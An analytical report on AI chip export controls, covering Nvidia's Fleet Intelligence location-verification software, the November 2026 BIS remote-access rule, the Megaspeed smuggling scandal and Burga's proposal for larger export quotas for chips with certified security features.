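In the summer of 2025, while a chip-tracking bill was before Congress, Nvidia publicly opposed building controls into exported chips. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and Nvidia objected that hackers could use it too. A location check only reports where a chip is, though foreign buyers may not trust that it does nothing more.

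That December, Nvidia's *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* announced an optional monitoring service that customers could install. Nvidia promised fewer breakdowns, lower energy bills and a dashboard showing all of a customer's GPUs. It did not mention smuggling in the post, and it repeated that its chips contained no hardware tracking technology. Reuters reported that month that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Location was therefore probably part of the plan from the beginning, even if Nvidia preferred to advertise the other features.

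Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026. It offered the service free to owners and operators of its data-centre GPUs and to the cloud tenants who rent them, according to *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*. Nvidia had developed the service with feedback from early customers, including the neoclouds Lambda and IREN. Lambda's chief scientific officer praised its alerts and fleet health reports, which an operator would want even without export controls.

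Six months later, in a statement of 30 November that Martin quotes, Nvidia instead described the same software as a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of products for US export compliance. Nvidia said it would continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery, alongside the new requirement. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, so in early December neoclouds did not yet know when they would have to comply.

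Nvidia can enforce the requirement mainly by refusing to sell more chips to providers that will not install the software, since it cannot recall chips it has already delivered. A neocloud that plans to expand therefore has a strong reason to comply, much stronger than one that already has all the chips it wants.

### What the software collects and what it proves

The customer installs a small program, which Nvidia calls an agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the GPUs and the rest of the machine and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The description published with Nvidia's (2026) code lists the GPUs' power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error codes, as well as processor, disk and network use, driver versions, and containers (the packages in which programs run).

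Nvidia says that the agent collects only machine data and cannot change a machine's settings, and it has published the source code so that customers can check this. Nvidia does not present Fleet Intelligence as a way to identify workloads. But the agent collects data on power use and network traffic, the kinds of signal that Ansari's classifiers used to recognise AI training, so customers have some reason to worry that the data could be used that way.

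The integrity check is a form of attestation that runs daily or whenever the customer asks. The agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, and the customer's dashboard shows a pass or fail.

In confidential computing, the hospital sets the policy and decides whether to release its data. With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia makes the chip, supplies the reference values, runs the verifier and receives the result. This suits an operator that wants to find outdated firmware, but a foreign government that doubts Nvidia's independence from Washington would have to take more on trust.

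A pass does not prove where the chip is. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that newly enrolled machines appear as "Unassigned" until the customer sorts them into "compute zones" and groups. The dashboard map therefore depends on the customer's labels, and an operator could list a rack in Shenzhen as being in Johor. For independent evidence of location, the system uses data from the server and the delay in its communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

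Voltgrid News relays an estimate from CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would easily distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always from Singapore, because Johor's data centres are just across a narrow strait from the city. This imprecision could matter where a licence names one country or one building.

How good the delay is as evidence depends on the generation of chip. Fleet Intelligence supports three generations: Hopper, which includes the H100; the newer Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300; and Vera Rubin, the newest. It offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A timed reply is good evidence only if the chip itself has signed it, so for H100s the service seems to depend on the honesty of whoever controls the server. The H100 can already produce signed reports for confidential computing, so Nvidia may be able to close this gap with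 software. The service does not support older controlled chips such as the A100.

Even on a Blackwell server, Nvidia describes a signature only for the integrity measurements. The operator controls the machine that runs the agent, and because the agent's code is public, a competent engineer could write a version that reports false temperatures. Publishing the code lets customers check what data the agent sends, but it doesn't assure Nvidia that they are running the same code.

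### How many chips the software covers

Nvidia put the number of GPUs covered at more than 100,000 at the end of November 2026. It has not published the number of chips that could be enrolled, but its sales figures allow a rough estimate. At a company conference in October 2025, Huang said that Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China over that generation's lifetime and had already shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Huang was counting each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it contains two large pieces of silicon. Counted as whole chips, the total was

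4 million + (6 million / 2) = 7 million.

If all of those were still in use and nobody had bought any since, the 100,000 enrolled chips would be 1.4% of the total. Customers have bought many more. Huang expected sales of Blackwell and its successor to reach 20 million by the end of 2026, or 10 million chips after correcting for the same double counting. Adding the Hoppers gives 14 million, which lowers the share to 0.7%. Allowing for retired chips and a possible shortfall in sales, a fair estimate is about 1%.

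Nvidia says it built the service on experience from running "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs in its own cloud, so all its customers together may have enrolled fewer chips than Nvidia has in its own fleet.

The largest buyers, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have their own monitoring systems and little need for Nvidia's, so an enrolled share of about 1% six months after general release does not mean that 99% of customers rejected tracking. Uptake among neoclouds may have been much higher. If neoclouds outside the United States owned a tenth of the 14 million chips and accounted for every enrolled one, they would have enrolled 7% of their chips. Both assumptions are guesses, and the second is certainly too generous, since Lambda, which enrolled chips, is American.

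The total also doesn't show how many companies enrolled, in which countries, with which generation of chip, or how many did so voluntarily. Location and chip generation matter because 100,000 B200s in Malaysia would add a good deal to export enforcement, while the same number of H100s in Texas would add almost nothing. The reported condition for partner status in Southeast Asia, which Tom's Hardware relayed, looks like a halfway stage between the free option and the general requirement. Owners may have enrolled some of the 100,000 chips to meet that condition.

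### Why Nvidia charged nothing

Fleet Intelligence makes Nvidia's main product more useful, so Nvidia has a reason to give it away. A GPU that sits idle with a fault earns its owner nothing, and an owner whose GPUs break down less often can afford to pay more for the next batch. Take a neocloud with 1,000 GPUs that it could rent out at $2.40 an hour, about the middle of SemiAnalysis's range for an H100. If better monitoring kept the machines running for an extra 1% of the year, the gain would be

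1,000 × 8,760 hours × 1% × $2.40 ≈ $210,000 a year.

The 1% is an illustration, since Nvidia has not published a measured improvement. But an operator might install the agent for a gain of that size even if it doesn't care whether the US government knows where its chips are.

Customers also give Nvidia information in return for the service. Nvidia says the service will continuously gather anonymous fault data from all enrolled machines, and it plans to use the data to predict failures. Each new participant makes the predictions a little better for everyone, including Nvidia's own engineers, so Nvidia had a reason not to charge a fee, which would have kept participants away.

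Easier audits are the one benefit directly connected to export control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the records are used in BIS audits. A provider with a dated list of its chips and evidence that they are where they should be can answer an inspector faster than one that has to search a warehouse for serial numbers. The time saved is probably small for most companies in an ordinary year, but large for a company under suspicion.

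Fleet Intelligence is a poor measure of the verification premium because operators got it for free. It bundled the location check with fault detection, an inventory and an integrity check, and nobody offered operators the location check alone. They might have paid for the monitoring and demanded a discount for the tracking. Their enrolment shows only that the owners of about 1% of the chips found the whole package worth the trouble of installing.

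### The buyer who does not enrol

For export control, it matters most which buyers enrol. A neocloud that intends to keep its chips in Malaysia loses little by reporting their location. But as long as enrolment is optional, a front company that plans to send its chips to Shenzhen will decline, because the reports would reveal its crime.

The possible profit from diversion is far larger than the benefit a monitoring tool can offer. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that servers with eight B200s were selling in China for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, or up to about $489,000, roughly 50% more than in the United States. If a server sells for $450,000 in China and $300,000 in the United States, the difference is $150,000 per server, or almost $19,000 per chip, which comes to about $19 million for 1,000 chips. The neocloud in the example above would take about 90 years to earn that much from better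 uptime.

Smugglers have to share that margin with forwarders, brokers and anyone they bribe, and the price changes with supply. The same servers had cost more than 4 million yuan two months earlier. Even so, a small fraction of the margin would be worth more than every benefit Nvidia advertised for the software.

Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimate that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Tavenner cites a figure of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. If that figure is right, smugglers moved over four times as many chips in those two years as Fleet Intelligence covered by November 2026, and there is no reason to expect the two groups to overlap much.

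Optional tracking can still help investigators by narrowing the search, but only if nearly all honest buyers take part. Suppose exporters ship a million chips, smugglers divert 50,000 of them, and no smuggler enrols. The table shows the result for different enrolment rates among the owners of the other 950,000.

| Honest chips enrolled | Chips outside the system | Share of those that smugglers diverted |
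|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 5% |
| 10% | 905,000 | 5.5% |
| 50% | 525,000 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 145,000 | 34% |
| 99% | 59,500 | 84% |

If 10% of honest chips are enrolled, an inspector who picks an untracked chip at random is hardly more likely to find a smuggled one than before, but if 99% are enrolled, being untracked is strong grounds for suspicion. Most of the public benefit therefore comes from the last few honest owners to join, who probably have the least to gain from a dashboard. They are unlikely to enroll voluntarily, which is a good argument for making enrollment mandatory even if most of the industry is honest.

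Smugglers can still evade a mandatory requirement by buying through a kind of company it does not cover. Nvidia's condition applies to neoclouds outside the United States, so it does not cover universities or manufacturers that buy servers for their own use, and a front company can pose as either. A smuggler can also enrol, wait, and then unplug the machines. Nvidia would see that the chips had stopped reporting and would know who had them last, so it could refuse that company's next order. That would hurt an established neocloud, but not a shell company created for a single purchase. Chips also stop reporting when they fail, are moved or are retired, so somebody still has to visit the building to find out why.

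The software also cannot detect when a chip stays in Malaysia but a Chinese company uses it over the internet. That arrangement was largely legal until November 2026.

### The remote-access rule

BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). US export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting chips to a Chinese company, even though shipping the same chips to China required a licence.

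The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap without declaring remote access to be an export. It adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations, which requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, including Nvidia, server makers and distributors, to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to serve Chinese or other restricted companies above the threshold. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided learning the facts.

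The rule covers cloud providers in several ways, as Morrison Foerster explains. It also covers later changes of use. For example, a Malaysian neocloud that bought chips for local customers and later signed a large contract with a Chinese-owned customer can need a licence to put the chips to that new use. This applies even if the neocloud bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The rule still applies when the chips are inside a foreign-made server, because it lacks the exemption that many US controls have for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

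Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". For a neocloud, losing access to later generations of chips could be worse than a fine.

To know whether it needs a licence, a provider has to establish more than the name on the contract:

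- **Ownership.** It needs the location of each customer's headquarters and of its ultimate parent's. A Singaporean start-up can become a restricted customer overnight if a Chinese company buys it, so one check at the start of the contract is not enough.
- **The real user.** The rule covers computing provided "to or for" restricted companies. A reseller in Dubai may be renting on behalf of somebody else, and the provider has to ask.
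- **The total.** The threshold is an aggregate, and newer chips reach it sooner. About 330 B200s, or 42 servers, are enough, compared with about 760 H100s.
- **Connected sites.** The provider has to add up capacity across data centres that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. Two sites with 200 B200s each could exceed the limit together.

Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the aggregation method before BIS's comment period ends on 19 January 2027. It also suggests that providers with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. A provider that followed this advice would know much more about its own network than the rule requires.

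Fleet Intelligence provides almost none of this information. The agent can count a provider's chips and monitor how busy they are, which helps with the total, but it cannot show who owns a customer. It better suits the rule's other main part, the licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, because a record of location directly addresses the risk of diversion.

But that requirement exempts buyers based on their nationality, not on whether they can prove where their chips are. An American cloud company can receive chips in Johor without this licence, subject to reporting by the exporter. A Malaysian neocloud there needs the licence however carefully it tracks its machines. Nvidia's condition also requires the Malaysian firm to install Fleet Intelligence but exempts its American competitor. Even if the Malaysian firm accepts every check, it may wait longer for its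 chips than an American firm that hasn't accepted any.

### Megaspeed and the hearings

The rule and Nvidia's new condition arrived during a scandal. US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had smuggled Nvidia chips it had bought into China. In November 2026, news outlets reported that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy. Huang says he did not believe she was a spy during their relationship and never gave her sensitive information. He resigned as chief executive, reportedly under pressure from the board, which reinstated him 11 days later. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia, meanwhile, advised its data centres not to host or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed.

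Megaspeed was the kind of customer that optional tracking would have left untracked. It was a neocloud outside the United States, and Nvidia had to judge whether to trust it. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". He added that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

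Tracking makes such a defence harder to use, because the defence depends on what the company believed. A seller that receives daily reports from its customers' machines cannot easily claim that it didn't notice several thousand of them disappearing. This may be one reason chip companies were slow to want the data. But once the law penalises deliberate ignorance and a Senate committee is asking who knew what, having no records is also a risk.

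Huang also told the senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed new technology called Fleet Intelligence" to help detect and prevent smuggling. Twelve months earlier, Nvidia had introduced it as a way to keep GPUs cool and busy. Both descriptions can be true, but Nvidia's emphasis had changed markedly. Huang then conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and called for industry and government to work together. The concession is reasonable, since a smuggler can easily avoid enrolling, but it also moves some of the responsibility from Nvidia to the government.

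### Commerce, regulation and political pressure

Nvidia had good commercial reasons to build a monitoring service and give it away, and without one it could not have announced a tracking requirement within two weeks of the new rule. But those reasons do not explain the requirement itself. If Nvidia's aim had been to improve uptime, it would have had no reason to exempt American neoclouds, whose chips overheat just as often. It applied the requirement to the group that worries export officials.

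The rule explains more of Nvidia's decision, because it made sellers responsible for what they know about their customers' data centres. In its statement of 30 November, Nvidia presented the tracking requirement alongside a plan to apply the rule worldwide, and it encouraged Congress to give the rule a firmer basis in law. But the rule mainly concerns who uses the chips, and the tool mainly shows where they are, so a company that wanted only to comply would have started with customers' ownership records. The new condition also applies in every country outside the United States, although BIS cited diversion for only five.

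Pressure from Congress fits the timing best. Nvidia made its announcement the day before Huang was due to begin three days of hearings, and also created a chief compliance officer who would report to him and the board. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's judgement that the overhaul was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, used his opening remarks to ask whether companies like Nvidia could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security. With both parties hostile and the Chip Security Act still under negotiation, Nvidia had good reason to announce changes before the hearings.

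Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who supports compulsory tracking, has said that Nvidia privately called such tracking feasible. His account deserves some caution because he is an advocate and the conversation was private. But it is consistent with Transformer's report that the chips could already gather the necessary data, and Nvidia's own product has since confirmed it. If Foster is right, the obstacle in 2025 was Nvidia's unwillingness, and the company changed its position only when refusing became riskier than agreeing.

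The influence of the rule is hard to separate from that of the scandal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang affair. But *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported that in August officials were already considering limits on remote access, and Wiley describes the rule as "long-awaited". The scandal probably hastened a policy that was coming anyway. The same may be true of Nvidia's requirement, if the condition for partner status in Southeast Asia came first. Even then, Nvidia was responding to regulators and legislators, and there is no sign that customers had asked it to make tracking compulsory.

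Customers who now face the requirement judge it mainly by whether it will get them chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks had to go through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rules could vilify a whole region. He was more positive about Fleet Intelligence, saying that if promising to install it would help his customers get approval for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it".

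## Larger export quotas for chips with security features

Rudometkin would accept tracking if it got his customers their GPUs. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a 2025 proposal by Tao Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, would write that kind of bargain into the export regulations. A company in certain countries could buy up to 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had security features that BIS had certified. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.

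BIS never adopted the plan, and in November 2026 it abolished the exception that Burga wanted to amend. But Burga included draft regulatory text, so readers can work out how large the reward would have been, who would have received it and how easily it could have disappeared.

### The exception for small orders

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, in January 2025, put most of the world under some form of AI chip control. By Burga's count, only 18 countries were exempt. China and other embargoed countries remained cut off, and the more than 120 countries in between faced licence requirements and national caps. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to companies and countries that accepted certain safeguards.

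BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let exporters send a single end buyer up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance per calendar year, equivalent to 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Despite its name, the exception covered very powerful chips if the buyer stayed within this limit. The official notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* describes the permitted quantity as well below what is needed to train the most advanced AI models. Buyers could not use the exception for purchases through a distributor, and they had to notify BIS when they reached the limit.

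Burga valued 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, and expected smugglers to exploit the exception. Anyone can register a shell company online in hours or days, for as little as a few thousand dollars. Each company would have had its own allowance, and the exception set no limit for a country as a whole. Grunewald and Fist's central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Smugglers would have needed 83 shell companies to move that many, or 700 if the limit had been 200 chips per company.

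The cost of registering 700 companies would not have deterred anyone. An allowance of 200 H100-equivalents is enough for about 88 B200s. At the Chinese markup of almost $19,000 per chip calculated earlier, those would earn a shell company about $1.7 million before it paid its accomplices. The lower limit would have helped mainly because 700 unknown companies that each order just under the limit are harder to hide than 83.

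### What a chip would need to qualify

Burga would have applied the lower limit in two groups of countries that BIS had controlled since October 2023 over national security and missile technology. The plan added India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, where diversion appeared likely in modelling. The limit would also have depended on who owned the buyer, so a Malaysian company could not have avoided it by ordering for a data centre in Poland.

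A chip company that wanted the higher limit for its customers would have applied for a "High Security" certificate. The draft text has three criteria:

1. The exporter and BIS can easily verify, for example every month, that nobody has moved the chip to a prohibited destination.
2. The chip becomes much less useful for prohibited activities, especially for training AI models with military uses.
3. The feature resists tampering or reveals it, and is costly to defeat.

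Every chip would have had to meet the third criterion. The company could have chosen between the first two or met both.

Timed replies to nearby servers would satisfy the first criterion. Burga wanted this check to focus on avoiding false negatives, where a smuggled chip appears to be in a permitted place. A check that strict would also raise more false alarms about chips that are in permitted places.

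The second criterion goes beyond verification to enforcement. Burga mentions several methods, including storing an operating licence on the chip, which slows down unless the licence is renewed, and restricting the speed at which chips exchange data. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections would hurt it much more than the many smaller jobs that run on a few chips. Nvidia had publicly rejected kill switches, and foreign customers would probably see a chip that slows itself down as close to one. Most applicants would therefore have tried the location route first.

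Burga's example for the third criterion is an attack cost that rises with the number of chips. A smuggler pays only once if a single firmware flaw unlocks every chip, but if someone has to open each chip in a laboratory to extract its key, attacking 10,000 chips costs roughly 10,000 times as much as attacking one.

Under the draft, companies could have applied on the basis of location checks 60 days after publication, because advanced chips already had the necessary functions. They could have applied on the basis of reduced usefulness after ten months. That looks optimistic, since Burga also writes that some mechanisms for reducing usefulness may need years of research before they are secure.

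The chip companies would have had the burden of proof. They could have hired outsiders to attack the feature, offered rewards for reported flaws, met existing security standards or tried it on a small number of chips first. BIS would have judged the results with technical help from the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One certificate would have covered all identical chips. Burga contrasts this with an existing BIS procedure of reviewing each shipment separately, which both the agency and the industry have found cumbersome.

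After certification, exporters would have sent BIS regular reports on whether the chips still met the terms. They would also have had to report any evidence of successful tampering immediately, and BIS could then have revoked the certificate. The risk of revocation would have given the company a good reason to build a robust feature. Once the chips were in use, though, the company would have known the most about any flaw and would have lost sales by reporting it. BIS could have relied on these reports only if independent testing had continued after certification. Revocation would not have affected chips already abroad, although investigators would have known that a clean location record was no longer strong evidence.

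Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would meet only some of the draft's criteria. BIS, and not just Nvidia, would need to be able to verify a chip's location, and the tamper-resistance criterion would be difficult to meet because the operator controls the reporting software. A quota of this kind could have given Nvidia a commercial reason to close these gaps.

### What the extra chips are worth

For a buyer that wants the full allowance, certification adds 1,500 chips a year:

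(1,700 − 200) × $25,000 = $37.5 million in sales.

Few buyers want exactly the full allowance. The table shows how the extra sales depend on the size of the order.

| Chips wanted in a year | Without certification | With certification | Extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150 | None |
| 600 | 200 | 600 | $10 million |
| 1,700 | 200 | 1,700 | $37.5 million |
| 5,000 | 200 | 1,700 | Up to $37.5 million |

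The last figure is probably too high. A company that wants 5,000 chips needs a licence for most of them anyway, and it can put the other 1,500 on the same application. The reward is therefore largest for medium-sized buyers, which in this market are small neoclouds, universities and companies with their own servers.

The seller gains only its margin on these sales. At a gross margin of 70%, roughly Nvidia's company-wide margin in recent years, $37.5 million in sales leaves $26.25 million, assuming the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. When Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell the same 1,500 chips to a customer in Texas and earn about as much. The larger quota then adds little profit in the short run, although it may keep a customer in Jakarta from turning to a Chinese supplier. Burga argues that, over the longer term, broad restrictions push foreign buyers towards other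 suppliers and encourage them to design American components out of their systems.

A company needs to design and certify a feature only once, while the reward grows with the number of buyers. If the work cost $100 million, an illustrative figure, four buyers taking the full allowance would repay it in a year. A hundred such buyers would bring in $3.75 billion in sales, only 1.7% of Nvidia's revenue of $215.9 billion in its 2026 financial year, according to the investment writer Michael Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Those sales would easily justify an engineering project but might not outweigh a serious loss of trust among foreign customers. A smaller chip designer with few buyers in these countries would gain less from the same work.

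The buyer also gains, which matters because the seller can build the feature, but the check works only if the buyer cooperates. A neocloud that rented out 1,500 additional H100s for 6,000 hours a year at $2.40 an hour would take in $21.6 million a year, before paying for the chips, electricity and staff.

Because the draft sets the limit in units of performance, the reward would also have shrunk with each generation of chips. The difference between the two limits is 23.7 million units, enough for about 660 B200s. At the earlier price of $300,000 per eight-chip server, these would sell for about $25 million, a third less than the H100s. BIS would have had to raise the limit regularly to keep the incentive constant.

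Whether this counts as a reward depends on the starting point. Burga stresses that the plan would tighten controls without relaxing any. All chips already qualified for the limit of 1,700. Under the plan, a seller would have had to pay for certification to keep that limit, and its uncertified chips would have lost it. Nvidia would therefore have had reason to oppose the plan even if it intended to comply on the first day.

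### The end of the diffusion rule

The chip industry was already criticizing the rule the plan depended on. In comments dated 15 April 2025, the American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated". It objected that worldwide licensing and country quotas would cover mainstream products, including older and less advanced chips, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster.

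Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May. On 13 May, 118 days after the rule was published, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, would not enforce it in the meantime and would issue a replacement "in the future", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. If the original rule had contained Burga's text, companies could have applied with location checks from mid-March, but the route for chips with reduced usefulness would not have opened until mid-November, six months after BIS's announcement.

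The legal position stayed unclear for another year and a half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the matter at Senator Warren's request. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO concluded in May 2026 that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The diffusion rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the government has five years to bring a case over a violation, so Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. This was a poor combination for a company deciding whether to invest in a security feature, because the restriction still carried some legal risk but nobody enforced it strictly enough to make an exception valuable.

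BIS ended the uncertainty on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the diffusion rule and the worldwide licence requirement. Gayed, who writes for investors and welcomes the change, lists the country quotas and the exception for small orders among the deleted provisions. Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS removed several licence exceptions but kept one for advanced chip manufacturing.

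No quota of the kind Burga proposed exists now. The new rule sets a threshold of 12 million units for computing power supplied to restricted companies, but a data centre cannot raise that threshold by installing safer chips. The closest thing to a current quota applies to China. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for exporting certain chips there, including customer screening and a cap at half the volume shipped to American customers. Security features in the chips do not raise that cap.

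Burga's proposal would still largely match the countries that need licences. BIS now requires them for the two groups of countries on Burga's list, for countries under an arms embargo, and for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The last four are among the six countries that Burga added. The BIS requirement does not cover the other two, India and the Philippines.

With the exception gone, a Malaysian company without an American parent generally needs a licence for even fifty H100s. An allowance of 1,700 certified chips would therefore be a much better incentive than the original bargain, but also riskier for the government. In 2025 Burga could argue that a broken security feature would leave controls no weaker than before, because ordinary chips already had the same allowance. Today a broken feature would let each buyer obtain 1,700 chips that BIS would otherwise have reviewed.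 Companies can still argue for such an allowance in their comments on the new rule.

### Two precedents

Burga's main precedent is a 2016 change in how BIS treats encrypted data. Export controls cover technical information as well as goods, so an engineering company that stored controlled designs on a foreign server could be exporting them. Under the change, sending or storing unclassified technical data no longer counts as an export if the data stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a recognised federal standard or an equivalent, and nobody deliberately stores the data in an embargoed country.

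The exemption has lasted, and the State Department, which controls military technology under separate regulations, adopted a similar one that took effect in 2020. Burga attributes the State Department's decision to the success of the earlier exemption. All major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the BIS standard and advertise this to customers. Consultants had advised companies to follow the standard because it simplified compliance and let them serve customers who needed to send sensitive data abroad.

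This is good evidence that companies will adopt a safeguard to escape a restriction, but the circumstances were more favourable than they would be for chips. There was already a recognised encryption standard, and laboratories could test products against it. Companies qualified by meeting the conditions, without having to apply. Their customers also wanted encryption to protect their own secrets, so the cloud companies would probably have offered much of it anyway. Burga gives no figures that separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of this demand. Any advantage the first adopters had did not last, because all the large providers now meet the standard and none of them can charge much extra for it.

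The second precedent, which got less far, was a Commerce Department proposal in January 2024 to make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large AI training runs by foreigners. A provider could have avoided the identification requirements by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse of its services. This exemption would have suited the largest providers, which already have security teams looking for fraud and hacking. For a small provider, collecting identity documents might have been cheaper than building such a programme and persuading the department to approve it.

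The proposal seems to have stalled. The department had not issued a final version when Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, and it is unclear whether the department still intends to finish it. Since no provider could earn the exemption, nobody learned how many would have wanted it. The November 2026 rule restores part of the underlying duty by requiring overseas data centres to check who owns their customers. The exemption that BIS highlights in its summary is for a type of work, the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so a data centre cannot earn it by adopting better safeguards.

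### Objections to conditional controls

A chip company might complain that it could not tell in advance what would pass, because the draft uses phrases such as "significantly decrease" and "costly to circumvent" without putting numbers on them. Burga left them open on purpose, since an agency that writes precise specifications for immature technology may choose badly and then be stuck with them. Under the draft, BIS would set the goals and companies would find ways to meet them. This is sensible for chips that slow themselves down, where nobody knows yet which design will work, but it leaves more uncertainty than necessary for location checks. BIS could state how often a chip must reply, how large the area of its possible locations may be and how many days without a reply count as a failure. Burga accepts that a formula could work for these better-understood checks, and a designer would be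 more willing to invest if it knew the exact requirements.

BIS might also lack the staff. It had already required location checks for one class of approved buyers, but Burga describes the agency as chronically underfunded and understaffed, and gives this as one reason it has not done more. One certificate per chip model would keep the number of applications small, and the companies would pay for the testing. But evaluators paid by Nvidia have some reason to please it, so BIS would still need engineers able to challenge their findings. It would also need people to read the regular reports, whose volume would grow with the number of chips sold.

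An applicant would also have to trust more than one agency. According to BIS's press release, the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The BIS engineers who helped a company through certification might therefore have little influence over whether the reward stayed in place.

Someone may also defeat the security feature after export. For location checks, Burga replies that a chip taken offline raises an alarm, and that perhaps only a state could fake the positions of thousands of chips. Burga therefore would not relax controls on China or Russia in return for security features, since those governments have the means and the motive to break them. The reply is fairly convincing for location checks, because a smuggler gains little by taking a chip offline if somebody investigates the alarm. But investigations need inspectors, and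 BIS is short of those too. The reply is weaker for chips that slow themselves down, because once somebody removes that restriction, the chip works normally and nobody needs to keep up a deception.

I find no equally good answer to the problem that the reward lasts only as long as the restriction.

A company that spends money to qualify for an exemption loses its advantage if the government later lifts the restriction for everyone. If the restriction has a 50% chance of ending each year, the company can expect only one year of rewards on average. Lobbying against the restriction may also pay better than complying with it, since a company that succeeds gets all the sales without the engineering costs. The industry objected to the diffusion rule in April 2025, and the government abandoned it in May.

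The opposite risk is that the government tightens the restriction after a company has adapted to it. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to stay within the limits for sales to China. In April 2025 the government required a licence for it, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In August the company obtained permission to resume sales in return for 15% of the revenue. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes this arrangement as legally contested. The H20 shows that a chip designer will change its product to reach an export market, which supports Burga's main assumption. But Nvidia also has reason to doubt that meeting current conditions will secure future sales. Guaranteeing that certified chips would keep their allowance for, say, five years would help if a later administration honoured the guarantee.

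Congress could avoid the problem by requiring security features, with some flexibility over the method, as supporters of the Chip Security Act propose. Burga thinks a mandate is reasonable for location checks, which can use functions already on the chips. Burga prefers the quota for features that still need research, because a mandate could force companies to install something that costs too much or slows the chips down.

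### Paying for adoption directly

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle to hardware governance than technical feasibility, and proposes two incentives. Governments would ease export rules for manufacturers that build in certified safety features, and development banks or dedicated funds would pay for pilot programmes in poorer countries, which would use verified chips in public services such as health, farming advice and education. The subsidy doesn't depend on export restrictions, so it would still be an incentive if they were repealed.

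The pilots would reach buyers that a quota would not influence. A health ministry that needs 100 chips gains nothing from a limit of 1,700, but it might accept verified hardware if someone else paid part of the price. Gomes does not estimate the cost. However, pilots would attract the institutions least likely to smuggle chips, so they would test whether the checks work in practice without making diversion much harder. Burga's quota would at least have restricted purchases by companies that refused verification.

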